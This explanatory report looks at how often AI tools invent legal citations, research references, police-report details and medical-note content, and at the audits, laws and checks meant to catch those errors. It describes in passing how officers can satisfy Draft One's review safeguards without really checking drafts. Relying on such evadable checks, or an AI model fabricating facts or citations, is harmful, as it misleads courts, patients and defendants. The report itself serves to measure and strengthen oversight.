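An invented citation gets into the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a written decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. If the parties settle first, or the judge ignores the citation without comment, there may be nothing to find. The database doesn't show what share of filings with invented citations lead to a recorded decision. If it were one in ten, the 1,492 US entries would represent about 15,000 such filings. If it were one in a thousand, they would represent about 1.5 million. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI either, so the database can't be used to calculate how often those filings contain invented citations.

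Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but a list of detected cases is weak evidence that few exist.

Three legal scholars, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park, tried to measure how often court filings contain invented citations by checking citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reports that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Lawyers have always mistyped volume numbers and got page references wrong, and the scholars found it very hard to tell these mistakes from AI inventions at scale.

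This is good evidence against a huge jump in bad citations across all filings, but much weaker evidence against a small one. If AI had raised the rate from 6% to 6.3%, ordinary variation between years could easily have hidden the change, even though an extra 0.3% of the citations in millions of filings would be a large number of fake citations.

Researchers can also measure how often chatbots invent citations in drafts that no one has checked yet. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At the GPT-5.1 rate,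 a draft with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented citation, if the errors were independent.

That result casts doubt on Charlotin's explanation for the decline but doesn't necessarily contradict it. The experiment ends with a model from 2025, and the decline began in 2026. Many lawyers also use paid models or tools that search for real cases, and some check the draft before filing it.

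### Invented references in research papers

The rate of invented citations is easier to measure in science, because large databases cover most of the literature and fewer real references fail to match. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched two large academic databases for the title in each reference and found matches for 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and helped correct badly extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked up in Google Scholar.

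They didn't assume that the references still unmatched were fake. Instead they took the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as the normal level of human and software error, and counted only the excess above it. This is much like correcting an automated grader for its false alarms. By August 2025 the excess was clear in all four collections they studied:

| Collection | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
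|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in these collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. The method can't identify which individual references are fake, and the total would be too high if something else also made recent references harder to match, such as databases taking a while to list new papers. But fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the researchers' explanation.

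The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers in which at least half were unmatched became only slightly more common. A reviewer who looks up two or three references from a list of 50 will usually miss a single fake.

A second, stricter audit found far fewer. *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, looked for references whose titles match no existing publication. It found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the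 first seven weeks of 2026.

Both audits found a sharp rise starting in mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in their whole audit. One plausible reason, from a reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article, is that the Lancet audit left out the 23% of references that had no working identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Invented references are especially likely to lack one. If the comment is right, one in 277 is a minimum, and the true rate may be many times higher.

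The Lancet audit drew other criticism. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, said the letter gave too few details about the AI that separated fabrications from formatting errors, though the researchers had validated it on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, objected that the audit treated a reference essential to a paper's conclusion the same as one cited in passing.

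Individual readers find fakes too. Retraction Watch describes a librarian who discovered that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery didn't exist. The reader who commented on the Lancet audit searched for reference lists naming both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and found more than 300 suspicious articles. Like complaints about chatbots, these discoveries don't show how common the problem is.

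### Reports that nobody has to check

Invented citations are harder to study in consultants' reports. Many of these reports go only to the client, who probably reads the recommendations more carefully than the footnotes. No opposing party has a reason to check the sources, and if someone does find an invented citation, no judge or journal records it.

The known cases therefore come mostly from published reports. One was a KPMG report about AI that contained many AI hallucinations, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI...* (June 2026). The article also relays a warning from GPTZero that invented citations are increasing. GPTZero makes AI-detection software and so has a commercial interest in that warning, but anyone can look up the references in a published report. Retraction Watch had earlier reported at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity.

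A March 2026 study cited by Axios found that service workers neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If the same is true of consultants, their private reports may be worse than public ones, because they have the least reason to check reports that outsiders will never see.

### How automated checking works

Software can check a reference in four steps:

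1. Parse the citation, which means splitting it into parts. For a paper, these are the authors, title, journal and year. For an American case, they are the parties' names and a code such as "995 F.2d 348", which gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page.
2. Search a database for it. CourtListener, a free service run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, can match citations against more than 18 million in its collection.
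3. Compare the record with the citation. The code 995 F.2d 348 belongs to a real case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, so a brief that gives it for a case with another name has a problem.
4. Read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.

The first three steps catch entirely fake cases. Their main weakness is false alarms, since a missing record may only mean that the database is incomplete. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test set contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as invented, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25%. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* notes that many unpublished opinions have only a Westlaw number, so a person without a subscription may be unable to tell whether they exist.

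A fake reference may also look unusual before anyone searches for it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that invented ones tend to list fewer authors. When three or more models produced the same citation, it was real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for citations overall. Such agreement could help a checker decide which citations to look up first, but fewer than three models might produce a correct citation to an obscure paper.

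The fourth step is the hardest because the checker has to understand both the source and the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 models on real legal citations that the researchers had altered. The models detected 93–100% of citations changed to a different case, but when the case was right and the page was wrong, they caught only 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page if it was about the right topic. Even with its reasoning effort set high, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions. Telling a model to check the cited page more strictly caught more errors but also produced more false alarms.

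A false description of a case is more serious than a wrong page number, which is usually harmless, and looking up the citation can't detect it. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The cited cases were real, so only someone who had read them could tell that the descriptions were still false. The defendants noticed and wrote to the court again, and the court issued its opinion on sanctions in November.

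Even a real, accurately described case may no longer be good law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that checking whether a court has overturned a decision usually takes a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts have treated the decision. Commercial citators require a subscription.

As with any automated grader, a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rare. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 had the best overall score in Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's test. It caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test set were false, so if each flag corresponds to one citation, the tool raised roughly six false alarms for every 100 correct citations. At the same rates, in a more realistic batch of 1,000 citations with 10 false ones, it would flag about six of the false ones and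 64 of the correct ones.

A law clerk could look up the 70 flagged citations in an afternoon instead of checking all 1,000. But it would be reckless to reject filings or accuse lawyers based on the flags alone. This would hurt people without a lawyer most, since they often can't access the database that would prove their citations are real.

Academic search tools such as Consensus and Elicit can also prevent invented references by retrieving real papers and using ordinary code, rather than the language model, to verify each citation. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from such tools and concluded that they almost never invent papers. The tools still make small errors in citation details and sometimes cite a real paper for something it doesn't support.

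### What courts and publishers require

American lawyers are responsible for everything they sign, whichever tool produced it, and some courts have added more specific duties. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Other courts require people to disclose that they used AI. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months, and then imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years.

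Sobel, Liu and Park argue that courts shouldn't treat a bad citation differently because AI produced it. This makes sense as a rule for punishing lawyers, since a fake case misleads the judge whatever its source. But requiring people to disclose their use of AI would be more useful for measuring AI errors than requiring them to promise accuracy. If everyone who used AI had to say so, and courts counted the declarations, researchers would finally have a rough count of AI-assisted filings. However, people who don't check their citations may well fail to declare their use of AI too.

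Publishers mostly rely on screening. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends back papers with worrying references and usually rejects a paper if they make up more than a small proportion of its references. PLOS said it was exploring systematic checks. According to Tay, anyone who submits a paper with obviously unchecked AI text, such as invented references, to the preprint server arXiv now faces a one-year ban.

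Researchers disagree more about what should happen to papers already in print than publishers do about screening. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, prefers a correction when one or two incidental references are fake, as in most cases. When his team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken neither step for more than 98% of the affected papers.

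There's little evidence yet that any of these rules work. Before arXiv introduced its ban, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of invented references in submissions got past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The moderators' and journals' checks weren't designed to catch fake references, so dedicated screening could do much better.

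Punishment doesn't always stop a lawyer from citing invented cases again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the error and then did. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language for the ABA Journal, notes that no survey tracks how carefully lawyers now check their citations. The drop in Charlotin's numbers could reflect stricter rules, better models, more careful lawyers or judges who no longer bother to write about the problem.

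Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make US courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. These reports would fill many of the gaps in Charlotin's list, but they would still count only the people courts caught. To estimate how many they miss, a court could have clerks look up every citation in a few thousand randomly chosen filings each year. Software could do the first pass, with the usual human checks.

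## Police reports drafted by AI and California's law on keeping the drafts

A false sentence in a police report is harder to catch than an invented court case, because no database lists what happened during an arrest. The best record to check it against is usually the officer's body camera recording. Some American police departments now use software that turns those recordings into draft reports. Prosecutors rely on police reports when they decide whether to charge someone, and officers reread them before testifying months or years later.

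The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Departments in Michigan were still deciding whether to use it in October 2026, according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026).

### From the recording to the signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

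1. The camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words.
3. Draft One suggests details that would improve the report. The officer can type or dictate these and anything else.
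4. A language model writes the narrative from the transcript and the officer's notes, with bracketed gaps where it lacks information.
5. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and types their name under a statement. By default it says that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

Because the draft comes from the audio, a nod or a knife on a table appears in it only if someone mentions it aloud or the officer adds it.

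Departments can turn on two safeguards against officers signing drafts carelessly. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Neither shows that the officer checked the draft against the recording, because an officer can spot the absurd sentences by skimming and meet the word requirement by moving words around.

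When a department creates a new user role in Axon's evidence system, people in that role can by default read transcripts but not play the footage. If the software mishears a sentence, they will see the same mistake in the transcript and the draft, and they can't check either against the recording.

Draft One also refuses by default to write reports about felonies or arrests, but departments can change this.

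### The missing draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the product kept neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers copied the text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. An Axon product manager had told a panel that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

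Axon logged when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement. But the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a four-month period, but only because it required a notice in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Axon had better records than its customers, and when a Colorado department struggled to answer a journalist's request, the company exported the list from its internal data.

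Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports Axon's reply that saving only the final report has long been standard. Another Axon manager said that nobody makes an officer save every draft typed in a word processor. That comparison isn't fair because Draft One writes some of the text, so someone who finds a false sentence also needs to know whether it came from the officer or the AI.

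Suppose a shopkeeper tells an officer, "He didn't push me." The recording settles what the shopkeeper said, but only the draft can show how the report came to say something else:

| First draft | Signed report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "pushed" | "pushed" | The draft was wrong and the officer missed it |
| "did not push" | "pushed" | The officer introduced the error |
| "pushed" | "did not push" | The draft was wrong and the officer corrected it |

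Without the draft, the first two cases look identical and the third leaves no trace.

Even with the draft, an auditor could mistake an officer's error for the software's. The officer may have mistakenly typed "suspect pushed owner" into the notes before the software wrote the draft. Axon doesn't store those notes, and its log records only that the officer provided some.

### What California requires

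California's SB 524 began with the state's public defenders' association, whose director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth" even when they contain errors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a Police1 article that Caribbean Focus reposted. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2025) publishes, has six main provisions:

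- notice: the report must name every AI program used and state that it was written "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence"
- signature: the officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct
- first draft: the department must keep the first version the AI produced for as long as it keeps the official report
- audit trail: for the same period, the department must have a record of who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report
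- status of drafts: only the signed report counts as the officer's statement
- vendors: the company can't sell or share the department's data, except for the department's own purposes or under a court order, but it can access the data to fix problems, reduce bias or improve accuracy

Earlier versions of the bill went further, with one requiring departments to keep every draft and several requiring the notice on each page. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes the notice as mandatory on every page, but the final text also allows it "within the body of the text".

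Losing the intermediate drafts matters little for measuring accuracy, because an auditor who has the first draft and the signed report can see which errors the officer removed or added.

A more serious weakness concerns the recording. The department must identify the footage it used, but SB 524 doesn't require it to keep that footage. If the department's other rules let it delete the recording before the report, a kept draft will still show who wrote a disputed sentence, but there may be nothing left to show whether the sentence is true. (AI-written medical notes have a similar problem.)

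The law's definition of AI may also leave out some reports. It covers software that drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that drafts from a few typed notes. Some officers use public chatbots, according to *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

The memo names only one other state with a law on AI police reports, Utah. Utah's law requires departments to have a policy on which AI tools employees can use and for what. A report written with AI must include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked it. As the memo describes it, Utah's law doesn't require departments to keep AI drafts, as California's does, so a Utah department can comply fully and still be unable to say which sentences the software wrote.

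In August 2026, three departments in Wyoming were testing AI for reports and evidence, although no state law specifically required them to keep the AI's original draft or disclose that they had used AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), which relies on reporting by Cowboy State Daily.

### How Axon changed the product

Before SB 524 passed, EFF warned that Draft One couldn't comply with it as the product then worked. Axon responded by building a feature to keep the drafts, scheduled for December 2025. Axon says in its guide that the feature supports new legislation on retaining drafts. Departments across the United States can use it, so California's law has made this kind of audit possible in other states too.

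Axon's feature for saving drafts is off by default because, the company says, departments should update their policies before they start storing drafts. A California department that never turns it on would violate SB 524 unless it saves the drafts another way. The law doesn't require departments to disclose whether or how they save them.

When the setting is on, Axon saves the unedited draft that the officer saw before inserting it into the report. The saved copy does not include the planted absurd errors or any later edits. Administrators can download the saved drafts by officer, by recording or, in Axon's own records system, by report.

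A second setting deletes each draft once the department has deleted all the recordings it was based on. That would violate SB 524 if the department keeps the report longer than the recordings. Axon tells departments that must keep reports longer to leave this setting off. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative as part of a partial seal also deletes the whole draft, unless someone downloads it first.

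The month before EFF published its findings, Axon's *FAQ* (2025) for police departments described a project to learn "how accurately Draft One is transcribing reports". A language model compares the draft with the submitted report, removes personal details and summarises the officer's changes. Departments can withdraw, and Axon says none of its employees looks at the original data.

Axon could use this comparison to learn which parts of a draft officers rewrite most often. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because the comparison Axon describes doesn't involve the recording. It would miss a false sentence that an officer overlooked, and it would count an added detail, such as the colour of a car, as a change even if everything in the draft was true.

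### Errors that officers and prosecutors have found

The most famous error came from Heber City, Utah, where an AI-written report said an officer had turned into a frog. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes an interview in which a police sergeant explained that the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Nobody would be convicted because of that error, but dialogue from a crime drama could have produced a far more believable one.

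Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found a less obvious mistake in an otherwise excellent report, which mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. They warned police that officers who certify such reports would be "proven wrong" in court, and defence lawyers could bring up the false certification in later cases. The office refuses any narrative written with AI's help, though it hopes the tools will become reliable enough to accept.

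Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, acknowledged a related worry in an Associated Press report that Fortune (2024) republished, saying prosecutors never want an officer to testify that "The AI wrote that, I didn't." But prosecutors disagree about how to respond. Police in Boulder, Colorado, started by using Draft One for minor crimes such as shoplifting, and the district attorney's office asked them to use it more widely, according to Boulder Reporting Lab.

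The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, organised by the memo's author, that used three kinds of AI to produce police reports. In one assault case, the input stated that the victim wasn't taken to a medical facility and gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Error rates varied between products and types of report, but the memo doesn't give the rates.

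The researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prepared reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text, and officers might read more carefully when a real case depends on the report. Still, the result is direct evidence against assuming that an officer who signs a report has caught its errors.

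### The controlled studies

The best evidence on Draft One comes from Ian Adams, a former police officer and now a criminologist at the University of South Carolina. In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Adams and colleagues had 92 senior officers rate 80 finished reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The reviewers had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports, but they could identify the AI-assisted ones no better than chance.

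Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to Adams's summary for the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Overall quality did not differ reliably, and reviewers approved about 22% of each kind.

The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.038, but accuracy was one of six dimensions rated. If the software made no difference and the six ratings were independent, there would be about a 21% chance of at least one p-value that low. AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions, which has a p-value of 0.031, the probability of six coin flips all landing the same way. But that calculation also assumes the ratings are independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several dimensions at once.

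Adams also describes the measure as "perceived accuracy". A report can sound convincing but be wrong about who held a knife, and a reviewer needs the recording to tell. The study tested reports that officers had already edited, so it can't show how often the AI drafts were wrong.

Better evidence exists on whether Draft One saves time. Axon has promoted the product with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that Adams thought the number "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates. He ran a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, covering 755 reports by 85 officers, and found no significant effect on how long reports took. The trial was limited to one medium-sized department and an early version of the product.

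A British study was less favourable still about another tool, which turned interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the tool's first version produced hallucinations and text that was harder to read than officers' own. Adams told the ACLU that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

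These time results also matter for accuracy. An officer who checks a draft carefully has to replay the relevant parts of the recording, which uses up some of the time the software is supposed to save. A department that buys Draft One to shorten paperwork may be reluctant to require this check.

### Evidence that nobody has to examine

SB 524 requires police departments to keep much of what an accuracy audit would need, but it doesn't require anyone to draw a random sample of the drafts, compare them with the recordings or publish an error rate.

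Boulder's police chief, Redfearn, told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that his department would compare reports with body-camera footage every month. He had earlier told a civilian oversight panel that police had seen no "problematic issues" in any test case. That statement means little without the number of cases. Even if police had tested 30 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 10%. If the monthly comparison covered only signed reports, it would miss every AI mistake that officers had corrected before signing.

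With the drafts, a department could measure how often the software makes errors and how well officers correct them. Suppose it checked 400 random reports and found that 48 of the drafts contained a false statement, and that officers had corrected 36 of those but introduced errors into four other reports. The drafts' error rate would be 12%, officers would have caught 75% of the faulty drafts, and 4% of signed reports would be wrong, give or take about two percentage points. At an hour per report, the check would take 400 hours.

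That is affordable for a large department, but about three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. A state could pool reports from many small departments and pay one team to check them. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the US Justice Department fund research on how to measure accuracy, then test each product and major update and share the results with police.

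The memo also suggests planting errors of the kind AI makes, to see how many of them officers correct. This would test an officer's attention much better than the squirrels do. The software would have to track each planted error and remove any the officer missed before the report became official. Otherwise, a plausible false sentence about a weapon could end up in a criminal case.

Outsiders can't easily do the audit. California exempts police reports from its public records law, as EFF explains in its guide to requesting them. SB 524 gives researchers no separate right to see the drafts. A defence lawyer may be able to get the draft and the recording in a client's case, but lawyers will look hardest at disputed reports, which are not a random sample of all reports.

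## Medical notes written by AI from recorded consultations

AI scribes use a recording of a consultation to draft the note that goes into the patient's medical record, much as Draft One drafts reports for police officers. Other doctors later rely on that note when they prescribe or operate, usually without being able to hear the consultation.

### From the conversation to the signed note

A typical scribe works in four steps:

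1. A phone or computer records the consultation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A language model picks out what matters and arranges it under headings such as history, examination, diagnosis and plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Software can mishear a word in the second step. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, says in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound alike and that confusing them can reverse a sentence's meaning. The third step can go wrong even when the transcript is correct. When one of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

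Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes. The errors they found include these:

| What happened in the consultation | What the note contained |
|---|---|
| The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| The dose was up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose |
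| The clinician spoke to the patient by phone and examined nothing | Physical examination findings |
| The clinician said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | No diagnosis |
| The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) | An ECG performed that day |
| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An aspirin allergy |

The last patient had chest pain. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

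*For the record*, a review of AI note-writing tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that a transcript only has to match what people said, while writing a note takes judgement about what to leave out. Two careful reviewers may therefore disagree about whether a missing detail is an error, though they can easily agree that a wrong drug is one.

### Why the recording matters

An invented examination finding reads just like a real one, so a checker needs to know what happened in the consultation. The best evidence is the recording, which misses gestures and anything else left unsaid but is far more reliable than the patient's and doctor's memories a month later. A saved transcript is only a partial substitute, because it repeats whatever the software misheard.

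Patel, who writes the health newsletter AI-Rx, says most AI scribes delete the audio and transcript as soon as they have produced the note. A newsletter is weak evidence that most scribes do this, but some clearly do. The scribe company Tortus writes that its own data retention policies made it technically difficult to test for errors in live consultations.

Deleting recordings protects patients if someone breaks into the system. But hospitals then can't use the recordings to settle complaints about notes, and nobody can measure the error rate of past notes. Keeping the AI's first draft, as California requires for police reports, would not solve either problem.

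A company can check notes before it deletes the recordings. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* describes software that finds unsupported statements in notes and corrects them automatically. In real use, the share of notes without hallucinations rose from 34% to 86%, and Tortus reports a 92.7% reduction across 193,410 detected hallucinations. This is a sensible safeguard, and the vendor found problems in a striking share of its uncorrected notes, about two thirds. But those percentages cover only what the company's own detector could find. Any false statement it missed counts as correct, and outsiders cannot count these errors without the recordings.

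Many studies of real consultations rely on the clinicians' own judgement of the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and evaluated 356 of them. Fox and colleagues report that the most common problem was accidental omission, which affected 18% of the notes. The physicians were judging drafts about their own visits, so they were unlikely to notice that a detail was missing if they had forgotten it themselves.

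*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also used clinicians' audits of their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products, but an auditor who has the recording and the note can count the errors without knowing anything about the model.

### How Ontario tested its scribes

Ontario, Canada, did have recordings when it chose AI scribes for its doctors. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors, and clinicians can buy from them under an arrangement that began in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them.

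Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations. The vendors ran them through their systems and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations checked whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors didn't test any scribes themselves. They read the evaluators' comments and counted the problems:

| Problem in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
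|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Missed mental health issues, or key details about them, in both tests | 6 |

Every approved vendor had at least one of these problems. The invented content included referrals for therapy and blood tests, the statement "no masses found", and descriptions of the patient as anxious, none of which came up in the recordings.

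These figures are shares of vendors, not error rates for notes. Each of the 20 vendors produced two notes, and 12 vendors had a wrong drug in at least one of them, so between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes (30% to 60%) contained a wrong drug. Even that range is weak evidence about ordinary consultations, because all the vendors used the same two recordings. One unusual or badly pronounced drug name could account for all 12 failures.

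On the other hand, vendors produced the notes offline with no evaluator watching, which gave them an advantage they wouldn't have in a clinic. They had to attest that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. If any did, their scribes' real performance was worse than the evaluators saw.

The results hardly affected who won. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), and the approved vendors averaged 12 of those 20. A vendor's presence in Ontario, which included local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159 points (30%). Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum score for any single criterion. A vendor could therefore pass easily with zero for accuracy, but would need full marks on everything else if it got zero for its presence in Ontario.

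The auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario refused, saying the existing weights were appropriate once its mandatory criteria were included. But vendors met those criteria by stating that they did, including on whether their AI scribes produced comprehensive notes.

The agency accepted the other recommendations, though some of its promises are loose. It will set minimum scores for future purchases, "consider" live demonstrations and ask vendors whether it is feasible to make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. At the time of the audit, guidelines called for doctors to review the notes, but the scribes weren't required to make them confirm it.

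It will also require vendors to submit results of bias tests, whereas under the original process they only had to describe their controls. A scribe that transcribes certain accents poorly would make more mistakes in some patients' records than in others'.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, similarly noted that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. This is a fair objection to using the figures to describe today's scribes, but the scoring was still flawed because it would have given an accurate new system hardly any advantage over an inaccurate old one.

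In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that the hallucinations got too much attention and that the more important finding was the agency's reliance on unverified statements from vendors. That finding probably does matter more to anyone trying to learn how accurate scribes are. The province had a reference, expert graders and 40 notes, but the public learned the graders' findings only because an auditor read the file.

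### One note in three

Fox and colleagues' study is newer and much larger. The three scribes produced 565 notes from 142 consultations, and the researchers captured most of the notes in August 2026. Of the consultations, 57 were British recordings of real clinicians seeing actors playing patients, 45 were American encounters from a public research collection, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. One scribe received transcripts instead of audio.

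Language models checked the notes. One model searched each note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, rating 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each note with its transcript, under instructions to reject any proposed error they reasonably could, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 proposed errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

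Some of those errors might not happen in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records, and they often invented a name, sex or date that a record would have supplied. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the rate is 24.8%.

Clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real errors. These samples are not enough to show whether the models' strict standard excluded many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when given a list of suspected errors.

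The error rate depends heavily on that standard. When the researchers gave one of the models a more lenient instruction for about a fifth of the notes, changing nothing else, it accepted 79.0% of the proposed errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample contained an error.

This helps explain why published results on scribes differ so much. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of six products good or excellent, although all six left things out. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor-affiliated study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If such errors were independent, a note of 25 sentences would have a 31% chance of containing at least one, which is close to the figure of one note in three.

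To compare two AI scribes, a hospital therefore needs both products' notes on the same consultations, graded to the same standard. It can't make the comparison from each vendor's own figure.

### An advertised rate of one in 100,000

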